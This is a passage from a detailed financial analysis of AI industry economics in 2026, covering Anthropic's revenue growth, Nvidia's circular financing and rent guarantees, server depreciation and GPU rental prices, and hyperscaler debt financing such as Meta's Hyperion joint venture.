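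Still, the buyers were assuming that one company would have several hundred billion dollars in annual revenue by 2030. If Anthropic reached $540 billion and spent half on computing, that alone would pay for everything Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent in 2025 and 2026. So if AI revenue cannot repay the data centers, Anthropic's shares were far too expensive.

### What drives the growth

Most of the growth comes from businesses. In the twelve months to September 30, 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000, up from 950 a year earlier. About 250 paid more than $10 million. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, had paid at least $100,000, Almazora reports. These counts are firmer evidence of adoption than surveys in which managers say they use AI, because a company that says so may only have tried a free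 tool. But $100,000 is a tiny sum for a Fortune 500 company, so the Fortune 500 figure doesn't show how much these companies depend on Claude.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that a group of customers who paid $1 million a year earlier would now pay about $9 million, even after subtracting those who left. Anthropic's total revenue rose about twelvefold, so if the measure covers most of the business, customers from a year earlier probably account for around three-quarters of current sales. So Anthropic has grown mainly because customers who already used Claude began to use far more of it.

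Programming is a large part of this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion by February, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest cause of the company's growth. An agent works through many steps by itself, and each step uses tokens, the small pieces of text that Anthropic charges for. A programmer who once asked a few questions a day may now set several agents to work for hours, so Anthropic can earn many times more from the same customers.

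Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organizations have already pulled back on AI because of its cost. Existing customers can't multiply their spending by nine every year, since a company that spends 1 percent of its budget on AI would soon be spending most of it. Later growth must come from new customers or from AI taking over work that businesses now pay people to do.

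Consumers bring in less revenue than businesses, at least for Anthropic, which earned only about $3.2 billion in the first half from everything other than usage-based payments from businesses. OpenAI has many more consumers, but its growth also comes mostly from business. Its business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters, while its total revenue rose by nearly half.

### Falling prices and cheaper models

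Prices are falling, but this has not yet hurt revenue much. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with what it would have been at second-quarter prices. Revenue still grew 47 percent, but it would have grown about 52 percent without them. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have pushed Anthropic's prices down.

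If prices halve in a year, customers must use twice as many tokens to keep revenue level, and more than three times as many for revenue to grow 63 percent, the rate needed from $150 billion. Agents have made such an increase possible, but Anthropic's costs leave room for much deeper price cuts. According to Kahn's figures, serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from nearly 90 cents a year earlier. A rival with similar costs could charge half as much and still make money on each request, if it could pay for its research some other way.

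Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put more pressure on prices. A cloud company that offers one has no research bill to recover, so competition can push the price down toward the cost of the computing. Suppose a customer now pays a lab $100, of which the data center's owner receives $48. If the customer switches to an open-weight model at $55, its spending falls by almost half, but the owner may receive slightly more than before. Cheaper models are therefore a much greater danger to Anthropic's shareholders than to data center owners, as long as they need about as much computing. If they need much less, both groups lose unless usage grows enough to compensate. Croucher also notes that more efficient models could reduce the need for data centers.

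Whether customers will accept a slightly weaker model probably depends on the work. A company that sorts millions of customer emails has good reason to choose the cheapest model that does the job, but a company whose agents write software may pay double for fewer mistakes, because its programmers' time costs more than the tokens. Anthropic's growth in programming fits this, as does Mowshowitz's view that sales suffered in the third quarter when rival models got better. If he is right, customers switch quickly for quality as well as price, so no lab can count on keeping them.

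### Which disclosures would settle the amount

The most useful missing figure is the AI revenue of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, excluding payments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would replace the weakly supported upper half of the $110 billion to $210 billion range with an actual amount. If that revenue were $20 billion, the two labs would account for most of the demand, and the whole buildout would depend on them. Trouble at OpenAI would matter much less if it were $100 billion, because ordinary businesses would be buying AI from many sellers.

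The labs could disclose how much of their revenue comes from startups spending investors' money, and how spending changes over time among customers who joined in the same month. Anthropic's 900 percent figure covers a year in which agents suddenly became useful, and data grouped this way would show whether customers who joined in early 2025 are still spending more each month or have leveled off. OpenAI may have to publish much of this soon, since PitchBook reports that it too has filed a confidential prospectus.

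Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will be an earlier test. If revenue is above about $22.4 billion, the company will again have added more revenue than it did in the previous quarter, as Mowshowitz expects. If revenue is below about $19 billion, growth will already have fallen under the 60 percent a year that its listing price requires at a 20 percent profit margin.

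## How much of the demand is financed by the sellers

Nvidia's current sales of about $463 billion a year are more than twice what final customers pay for AI, so most of the money for its chips comes from buyers' other businesses, lenders and investors. Some of those investors are suppliers. In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from the supplier.

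Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so it reports $10 billion in revenue and $7.5 billion in gross profit. Buying the shares doesn't reduce its profit, because it received an asset in return. But Nvidia has $2.5 billion less cash, because it had to make the chips. Whether it really earned $7.5 billion depends on what the shares turn out to be worth, which depends on whether the lab finds paying customers.

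### How the Ohio deal works

Guarantees can also produce sales, and Nvidia has published many of the terms of a very large one. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that SB Energy, a developer of data centers and power plants, will build and own a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and that OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The buildings will be full of Nvidia chips. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank already partly own. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI.

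SB Energy's lenders need to know that its tenant, OpenAI, can pay for two decades, and OpenAI doesn't yet have the credit rating to reassure them. Nvidia has therefore guaranteed part of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, according to the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August.

| Company | Role | What it reports |
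|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents the campus and runs it | Customers' payments as revenue, rent as a cost |
| SB Energy | Builds and owns the campus | OpenAI's rent as revenue |
| Nvidia | Supplies the chips and guarantees part of the rent | Chip sales as revenue, the guarantee as a possible future payment |

Each generation of equipment on the campus could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to the company's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. At Nvidia's current margin, its gross profit would be $112 billion to $150 billion, more than the entire guarantee. So Nvidia could profit from the deal even if OpenAI later defaulted, as long as someone had already paid for the chips. But the chips would cost three to four times OpenAI's current annualized revenue, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

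If OpenAI stopped paying rent, Nvidia would have to make the guaranteed payments. Nvidia also guarantees a minimum value for the project, based on the costs of the data center, power and transmission, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. Nvidia says another tenant could take over the site. Anyone who had lent OpenAI money for the chips would have to recover it from OpenAI or sell the chips.

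The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the data centers open, starting in 2028. It shrinks over each phase's lease and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia hadn't yet paid anything under its guarantees. This is only slightly reassuring, because nearly all of the guarantees cover a campus that hasn't opened.

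The deal is circular financing by the definition used here, because Nvidia's guarantee helps a customer get the building it needs to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denies that it is circular, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." The most important question is where OpenAI will get the money for the rent. In the third quarter OpenAI spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue, so investors are paying about half its bills.

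### Whether the deals inflate revenue

Puga and colleagues at the European Central Bank concluded that such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". According to Lichtenberg, they reasoned that part of the demand a company reports comes from its own decision to finance the buyer. In Ohio, Nvidia's forecast of chip sales and SB Energy's forecast of rent both depend on Nvidia's guarantee, so an analyst who treated them as separate signs of strong demand would count one decision by Nvidia twice.

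The Ohio campus has added nothing to Nvidia's reported revenue so far, but it supports the forecasts investors use to value the shares. In the foreword to the ECB's November review, Boris Vujčić, the bank's vice-president, warned that circular financing makes it difficult to judge how much demand there really is. His claim is more cautious than Puga's and easier to defend, because a supplier's help inflates total demand only if the customer couldn't have bought the computing without it.

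Some of this support may only move sales from one supplier to another. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* points out that no competing chipmaker has offered credit support on this scale. If OpenAI would otherwise have filled a similar campus with chips from AMD or Broadcom, the guarantee shifted future sales from them to Nvidia without adding to total chip sales.

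Under its AI cloud agreements, Nvidia sells systems to companies such as CoreWeave and commits to renting back capacity that other customers don't take. The cloud company can withdraw that capacity from Nvidia whenever someone offers a better price. Nvidia's commitments under these agreements totaled $36 billion in July. They probably encourage larger orders, because they reduce the cloud company's risk of buying too many chips. If other customers rent all the capacity, Nvidia pays nothing and may receive a share of the revenue.

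### Gains on stakes in Anthropic

Alphabet and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic and also own part of it. When Anthropic sells new shares at a higher price, its existing owners can raise the recorded value of their stakes and report the increase as "other income". The gain raises net profit but not revenue or operating income, and the owners receive no cash from it. The ECB attributes other income at both companies to these revaluations.

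Lichtenberg gives no amounts for 2026, but a rough calculation shows how large they could be. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in June to $1.5 trillion at its listing price, so an investor with 10 percent of the company would have gained more than $50 billion. That exceeds Google Cloud's operating income, which is about $44 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. The calculation ignores the shares Anthropic issued in the meantime, which diluted older stakes.

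Nvidia reported that its holdings in other companies added $23.7 billion to its profit in the six months to July 26, or about 17 percent of its profit before tax. Those companies include AI labs and cloud companies, though not all of them are customers. The holdings could also produce a loss, and investors who value Nvidia on its net profit are partly paying for rises in other AI companies' valuations.

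A good year for Anthropic helps Alphabet's accounts twice, because Anthropic rents more computing from Google and Alphabet's shares in Anthropic become more valuable. A bad year would hurt both Google's computing revenue and the value of those shares. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly and have a daily price, Alphabet will find it harder to delay reporting losses on them.

### Guarantees on rent and on chips

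Google has agreed to back Anthropic's rent on three buildings in Hawesville, Kentucky, a smaller promise than Nvidia's. TeraWulf, a data center developer, is preparing the buildings, which Anthropic will rent for 20 years for about $19 billion. Google backed the rent so that TeraWulf could borrow against it. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the deal, based on a November filing by TeraWulf.

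Google's support depends partly on its own chips. For the first six years, Google can't withdraw from a lease while its TPU systems in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. The rent averages about $950 million a year. Based on the campus costs given earlier, equipment for the site's 401 megawatts of computing would cost roughly $11 billion, so a promise to cover the rent could support much larger chip sales. As in Ohio, the guarantor owns part of the tenant and hopes to supply it with chips.

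A chipmaker can also guarantee the resale value of its chips. Suppose a customer wants to borrow $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips, and will still owe $4 billion after three years. A lender that expects the used chips to be worth only $2 billion at that point may refuse to lend so much. If the chipmaker promises that they will be worth at least $4 billion, the lender can agree, and the chipmaker makes a $10 billion sale. If the customer fails three years later and the chips sell for $1.5 billion, the chipmaker owes the $2.5 billion difference.

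This is a residual value guarantee. Used chips are likely to be cheap when customers need less computing or when new chips are much better. The first case is dangerous because the chipmaker has to pay just as its own sales are falling. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes more than $3 trillion of commitments at seven large technology companies, including such guarantees.

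Lenders have reason to want this protection. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors value Nvidia's chips below what Nvidia thinks they are worth. Nvidia plans to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI computing over time, through financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone and other firms. If those firms take the risk themselves, the resulting sales will be much less circular than sales that Nvidia pays for or guarantees, but if they have Nvidia guarantee the chips' value, Nvidia will keep much of the risk.

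### What "disciplined and selective" has meant

Nvidia promised in November to be "disciplined and selective" about such support. It had used similar language in August, when it called its approach "strategic and disciplined" while announcing the Ohio deal. Its maximum exposure under guarantees then rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in one quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

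Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and its interim chief executive at the time, told analysts that the company was taking "a very strong look" at which customers to help. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and orders for computing are in place. Kress called this a clarification of existing terms, not a new policy. The terms limit one risk, since Nvidia won't owe rent for a campus that never meets those conditions.

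Nvidia's commitments to AI cloud companies fell from $36 billion to $32 billion, according to *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (2026), a report by the Korean outlet 아이뉴스24. Nvidia may have scaled back some deals, or other customers may have rented more of the capacity.

Technopolis News also relays reports that Kress resisted some of Jensen Huang's deals and cut the proposed OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. Huang returned as chief executive on November 23, less than a week after Kress spoke to analysts, so her remarks are weak evidence of what Nvidia will do.

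### How much of the sales and backlog depends on these customers

Nvidia doesn't report its sales to companies it owns shares in, but its published figures allow three rough comparisons. The last column is calculated.

| What the comparison measures | Amounts | Share of Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's purchases of other companies' shares, six months to July 2026 | $42.4 billion against $177.8 billion of sales | 24% |
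| Expected sales for OpenAI's use, per year through 2030 | about $133 billion against about $741 billion forecast for next fiscal year | 18% |
| Sales to data centers other than the hyperscalers', quarter to October 2026 | $47.5 billion against $115.8 billion of sales | 41% |

Nvidia's investments could have paid for at most about 24 percent of its sales in those six months. Some of the money went to companies that aren't customers, and labs also have to pay wages and rent. If half of the money came back as chip orders, Nvidia paid for about 12 percent of its own sales.

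More of Nvidia's sales depend on customers it supports than are paid for with its own cash. The OpenAI estimate is the roughly $600 billion of computing that Nvidia hopes to supply through 2030, including chips that OpenAI would rent through cloud companies, spread over four and a half years. Nvidia has also funded Anthropic, xAI, CoreWeave and Nebius. The 41 percent includes many businesses and governments that pay with their own money, but it excludes chips that hyperscalers buy to serve the labs. A reasonable estimate is that 20 to 40 percent of Nvidia's sales depend on customers it has helped to fund.

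The cloud companies' backlog is harder to divide. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and receives about $40 billion a year from it. Five more years at that rate would be $200 billion, or about 30 percent of Microsoft's backlog. If Anthropic owes Google a quarter of its $895.4 billion in commitments, that would be $224 billion, or about 39 percent of Alphabet's backlog. Together the two labs would account for about a third of the $1.2 trillion that Microsoft and Alphabet have under contract. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

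### When supplier finance does no harm

Optimists reply that suppliers of expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines finance planes. If a farmer buys a tractor with a loan from its manufacturer and repays it from the harvest, the sale is as real as one for cash. Nvidia similarly argues that many AI labs have strong demand but are growing faster than their credit histories can support.

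Nvidia allows some customers with good credit up to a year to pay, but its accounts show that in July customers owed it only about 60 days' worth of sales. This suggests that most buyers pay fairly promptly, though some may have borrowed the money elsewhere.

The reply fails if the final customers don't appear, as happened to the equipment makers that lent to telecom companies in the 1990s. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". That rules out idle chips, but labs could still be paying to use them with their investors' money.

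Google owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic's business brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so customers covered its computing bills. Google's revenue from Anthropic therefore came mostly from real demand. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are more doubtful evidence of real demand, because they roughly equaled everything OpenAI collected from customers in the third quarter.

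The most useful evidence would be a quarterly comparison of each lab's cash from customers with its computing bills. If payments from OpenAI's customers begin to cover its computing, wages and other running costs, its suppliers' support will look like ordinary credit to a young company. If the shortfall widens as its contracts grow, more of the cloud backlog will depend on new investors. Nvidia could also disclose its sales to companies in which it owns shares and what it pays to rent back unused capacity.

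If OpenAI can finance a large campus at a reasonable interest rate without a supplier's guarantee, that will be separate evidence that it can pay, because outside lenders will be risking their own money. The Ohio contract already includes a similar test, since Nvidia's guarantee ends if OpenAI's credit rating becomes good enough.

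## How long the chips keep earning

Whoever pays for the chips, customers have to rent them for long enough to repay the price. The useful life in a company's accounts affects its reported profit, but the revenue required depends on how long customers keep paying. If Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over eight years instead of six, its profit would rise, but it would have no more cash and its chips would last no longer.

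The table reworks the earlier example of a $41 billion campus, using Van Nieuwerburgh's costs, which include about $27.3 billion of computing equipment.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly depreciation on equipment | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $9.1 billion | $13.2 billion |
| 5 years | $5.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 6 years | $4.6 billion | $8.5 billion |

Using the chips for six years instead of five saves the owner $0.9 billion a year, while using them for only three costs an extra $3.8 billion a year. The $828 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 would require about $170 billion in revenue a year if the equipment lasts six years and $265 billion if it lasts three.

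An owner might charge $8.5 billion a year, expecting six years of rent. If customers leave after three, the rent will have repaid only about $15.6 billion of the $27.3 billion, after allowing for a 10 percent return.

### What the companies assume

Companies once commonly depreciated servers over three or four years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all since lengthened that period, and five or six years is now normal, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). The table draws on the annual reports of Amazon (2026), Microsoft and Alphabet, Meta's annual report via Hudson Labs, and Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*.

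| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Stated effect on 2025 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | January 2025: some cut from 6 years to 5 | $1.4 billion more depreciation, $1.0 billion less net income |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | January 2025: raised to 5.5 years | $2.92 billion less depreciation, $2.59 billion more net income |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | July 2022: raised from 4 years to 6 | – |
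| Alphabet | generally 6 years | – | – |

Small changes in the assumed useful life of equipment can change annual depreciation by billions of dollars. Meta's servers and network equipment had cost $98 billion by the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). Spreading that cost over 5.5 years gives roughly $17.8 billion of depreciation a year, while spreading it over four years gives $24.5 billion.

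Amazon cut its 2022 depreciation by $3.6 billion by raising the estimated useful life of its servers from four years to five, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It raised the estimate to six years in 2024, then lowered it to five for some equipment a year later because AI technology was developing faster. It also retired some equipment early, which cost $920 million in late 2024, Deep Quarry reports.

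Amazon shortened its estimate of its equipment's useful life in the same month that Meta lengthened its own, and critics take this as proof that managers pick whichever estimate suits them. Cooper disagrees, because accounting rules base the estimate on how long each company expects to use its own equipment. Meta runs its own services on its servers, while Amazon rents most of its computing to customers who may want newer chips, so both companies could be making honest estimates.

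Microsoft's change in July 2026 applied to buildings, not servers, and had little effect on profit. But it lowered the company's planned capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what Microsoft was actually investing (Fortune, 2026). Under American rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life generally counts as a purchase and enters capital spending. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one. Most of Microsoft's apparent cut to about $170 billion by October therefore came from the accounting change.

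### Burry's accusation

Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short* for betting against American mortgages, accused the hyperscalers in late 2025 of overstating how long their chips last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

That is about $59 billion a year. A company that spreads the cost of chips over six years when they last only three understates its annual expenses by a sixth of the chips' cost, so a $59 billion understatement would require about $350 billion of equipment. Amazon's servers and networking equipment had cost $172.5 billion by the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools, and adding Meta's brings the total to $270 billion. If chips last only three years, Burry's total isn't excessive and may even be low, but that lifespan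 is the weak point in his estimate.

The word "fraud" is hard to defend because the companies publish the useful lives they assume, and Amazon and Meta also published how their latest changes affected profit. A company that assumes too long a life also has to record the missed depreciation later. Suppose it spreads the cost of a $40,000 chip over six years, charging $6,667 a year, and discovers after three years that the chip will last only one more. It can't revise the profits it already reported, so it has to charge the remaining $20,000 in the fourth year, three times the usual amount, and explain that to investors.

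Cooper is more worried about the accounting rules. International rules require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, but American rules do not. If $70 of a $100 system is chips that last four years and $30 is cooling and cabling that lasts ten, separate depreciation is $20.50 a year for the first four years. Spreading the whole $100 over six years gives $16.67 a year. Burry may therefore be right that early profits are too high, even if no one cheated.

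The companies' main reply is that old chips are still working. Satya Nadella said on November 18, 2026, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). Shortly before Burry's accusation, Alphabet's head of infrastructure said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. Nvidia's finance chief has said much the same about the A100, a chip from 2020.

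Rajgopal answers that a chip still being in use doesn't prove that its depreciation is right or that the investment is profitable. An owner can keep almost any chip in use by charging little enough for it.

### Wear and obsolescence

Chips rarely wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026 after nine years and that Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, though the chips still worked.

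The failure rate of 9 percent a year often cited by people who expect a short life counts interruptions during Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. The training, which used 16,384 H100 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of those stoppages, but a restart fixes most memory errors. Staff at Delta, an American research computer, had to replace only six chips, which works out to 0.36 percent a year for its A100s and 0.82 percent for its H100s. The H100 rate is based on two replacements in under five months, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more. None of these figures cover the newest systems, which use far more power per rack.

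A chip that still works can lose its value when a better one comes out. Suppose a new chip does four times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. No customer with a choice will pay more than $1.50 an hour for the old chip. If a growing supply of new chips pushes their rent down to $3, the old chip's owner can charge only 75 cents. Once the rent no longer covers electricity and space, the owner switches the old chip off. An owner short of electricity may do so sooner, because the same power could run new chips that earn more.

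The $1.50 limit no longer applies in a shortage. Customers who can't get the new chip at any price bid against each other for the old one, so its rent can rise even as it ages.

### What old chips rent for

That has happened to the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. The prices below come from Zeoli. Spot prices are for computing rented without a long contract, so they aren't directly comparable with the other prices.

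| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | more than $8 | – |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

Burry made the accusation within weeks of the lowest contract price, and five months later the same chips rented for 38 percent more. The annual reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have published since then show no new cuts to server lives. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, thinks the rents on older chips are evidence against Burry's claim. They are evidence against a three-year life for chips bought in 2023. But Microsoft told investors in July that demand still exceeded its capacity, so these rents reflect a shortage and don't show what an old chip earns when new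 ones are easy to get.

The A100 has a longer record. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. Running one costs about 40 cents an hour, so a six-year-old A100 still earns roughly three times that. In August CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

When newer chips take over training, owners can use older ones to run models, which is less demanding. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, and slow ones hold up the rest. Answering users' requests can be split into smaller jobs that a few chips can handle.

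Resale prices would measure value more directly, but Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), owners rarely move a rack once it is installed, and lenders to CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid those companies to sell their chip servers in the ordinary course of business.

### The best years come first

Even if six years is the right useful life, equal yearly depreciation doesn't match the decline in a chip's earnings. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At March's contract price, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. Depreciation is $6,667 every year, so the reported profit on the chip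 would fall from about $25,800 in the first year to about $5,300 in each of the last three.

This makes a company look more profitable while its fleet is growing, because most of its chips are in the years when they earn the most. Zeoli estimates that depreciation equals 31 percent of the cash a fleet earns if the fleet grows 50 percent a year, and 40 percent if it stops growing. Part of the rise in Google Cloud's operating income, the optimists' best evidence, may therefore come from having so many new chips, and that part would shrink if Alphabet slowed its spending. Car-rental companies have a similar problem and adjust depreciation to used-car prices. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when electric cars lost resale value.

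The 2023 buyer's success is also a poor guide for later buyers. That H100 repaid its price within two years because its rent started near the top of the market. A chip that cost the same but started at $2.35 an hour, with its rent falling 18 percent a year as the A100's has, would earn about $41,000 over six years, barely enough to cover its price. Newer chips do more work and rent for more, but their owners face the same risk if they bought during a shortage and have to rent them out during a glut.

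### What rents in 2027 could settle

The best test of how long the chips keep earning will come when the first H100 contracts end and customers decide what to pay to renew them. Cape Fear Advisors argues that this second contract will determine what the chips are worth, but warns that some renewals will be between companies with close ties. Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it, so renewals with unrelated customers will be the most informative. Nvidia's promises to rent unused capacity could also hold prices up.

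If H100 contract prices fall 18 percent a year from March 2026, they will be about $1.90 an hour in March 2027. A price at or above that would mean the H100 is aging no faster than the A100 did, and a six-year life would look reasonable. Below about $1.50, a $40,000 H100 rented 70 percent of the time would earn too little to cover its running costs and six-year depreciation. If rents stayed that low, the chip's future cash flow would be less than its book value.

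Even then, a write-down might not follow. Alphabet, for example, applies that test to the smallest group of assets whose cash flows it can separate, so profitable new chips can make up for old ones in the same group. The problem would show up in chip rents before it showed up in the accounts.

High rents for older chips will rebut Burry's argument only if customers can also get new chips when they want them. If data centers are still selling out in 2027, even a rent of $2.50 an hour for the H100 would not show what it will earn once the shortage ends.

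## Whether the spending can go on being financed

Data-center owners pay for chips years before customers have repaid the cost. Until 2026, the biggest companies could mostly fund this spending from their own cash. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at roughly $97 billion in 2020. By 2025 it had passed $400 billion. The forecast for 2026 is over $800 billion, which for the first time is more than their combined operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before capital spending.

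### When spending overtook cash

Colliander reports that free cash flow turned negative at most hyperscalers during 2026. By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were spending more than they brought in. Microsoft is the exception, since its operations brought in about $13 billion more in its last fiscal year than it plans to spend on capital in 2026. The true margin is probably wider, because the planned spending includes some leases that Microsoft will pay off over many years.

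A company can have negative free cash flow without failing. Alphabet is still highly profitable and could stop needing outside money by building less. But as long as it keeps to its plans, it depends on investors, who can ask for better terms or refuse to provide the money.

### Where the outside money comes from

Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March 2026, and in June Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale, which would cover about 39 percent of its capital spending for the year. Amazon has to pay interest on its bonds and repay them whether or not AI earns anything, but Alphabet never has to repay its new shareholders, who instead get a share of all its future profits.

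Bonds have been the more common choice. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025, over three times the average of the previous five years, according to IESE, a Spanish business school. By mid-November 2026 they had sold more than $200 billion in the American market alone, Colliander reports, rivaling banks and other financial companies as the largest sellers of bonds.

The hyperscalers have also borrowed in euros. They had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, when Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) examined this borrowing for the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Big tech, big debt*. That is small beside their American debt, but most companies don't borrow in euros for as long as the hyperscalers do. The hyperscalers already account for nearly 8 percent of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. Investment grade means that rating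 agencies consider a default unlikely.

The Federal Reserve uses a broader measure, which includes loans for single projects. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing between January and October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Such borrowing rose from less than 6 percent of new investment-grade debt from companies outside finance in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

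AI debt's share of the bond market may itself limit how much more the companies can borrow. IESE Insight puts that debt at about 15 percent of the American investment-grade market. A pension fund that spreads its money across the bond market now lends a growing part of it to a handful of companies with the same plans. Funds often cap how much they lend to one borrower, and a fund that has reached its cap for Meta can't buy more Meta bonds, however high the interest rate.

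The companies can also borrow from private credit funds. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), predicted that private credit's role would grow rapidly and judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By June the BIS was much more worried, and compared the possible damage from an AI bust to that of 2008. Michael Arougheti, head of the investment firm Ares Management, expects AI to need more than $5 trillion through 2030, about $2 trillion of it for buildings and power. He expects the financing to move from shares and investment-grade bonds toward private credit and loans to heavily indebted companies. Ares makes money from such lending and so has an interest in promoting it, but the direction of the shift he predicts matches the Fed's evidence.

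### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known case of a company getting a data center without recording the debt that paid for it. Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which owned 80 percent of it. The venture raised $27 billion, and its bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58 percent, according to Lichtenberg. Meta promised to rent the campus and guaranteed its value at the end of the lease.

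In the pattern the BIS describes, investors put equity into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. The vehicle sells debt privately to insurers, credit funds and similar lenders, and builds the data center. The technology company, which usually owns a minority stake in the vehicle, pays rent, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", since the company owes regular payments much as it would on a loan. Bankers told Insurance Journal that such vehicles were becoming the usual choice for AI data centers (*AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*, 2026).

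At 6.58 percent, interest on $27 billion is about $1.8 billion a year. Repaying the debt with interest in equal installments over 20 years would take about $2.5 billion a year. The lenders could lose money if the tenant left early. If it left after four years, the vehicle would still owe about $24 billion on that schedule, and the campus might be worth only $15 billion in a market with many vacancies. Under a guarantee of the campus's value, the tenant would have to pay the $9 billion difference, up to the guarantee's cap. This is why investors could treat the bonds as nearly as safe as Meta's own debt.

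Several accounting rules keep the $27 billion off Meta's balance sheet:

- A company generally records the debts of another company only if it controls it. Blue Owl owns most of the Hyperion venture, so the bonds are the venture's debt.
- Under American rules, a tenant doesn't record a lease until the building goes into use. From then on it records the rent it has committed to pay, at today's value, but still not the landlord's bonds.
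- A company records a loss on a guarantee when it thinks it will probably have to pay. Meta says that payments under the Louisiana guarantee "are not probable".

Meta describes the arrangement in the notes to its accounts, but an investor who compares companies by their reported debt will miss it. In return for a campus and a lower debt figure, Meta presumably pays a higher interest rate than it would on its own bonds. Even after ten-year government yields rose to nearly 5 percent in November 2026, the 6.58 percent rate was still about 1.6 points above them.

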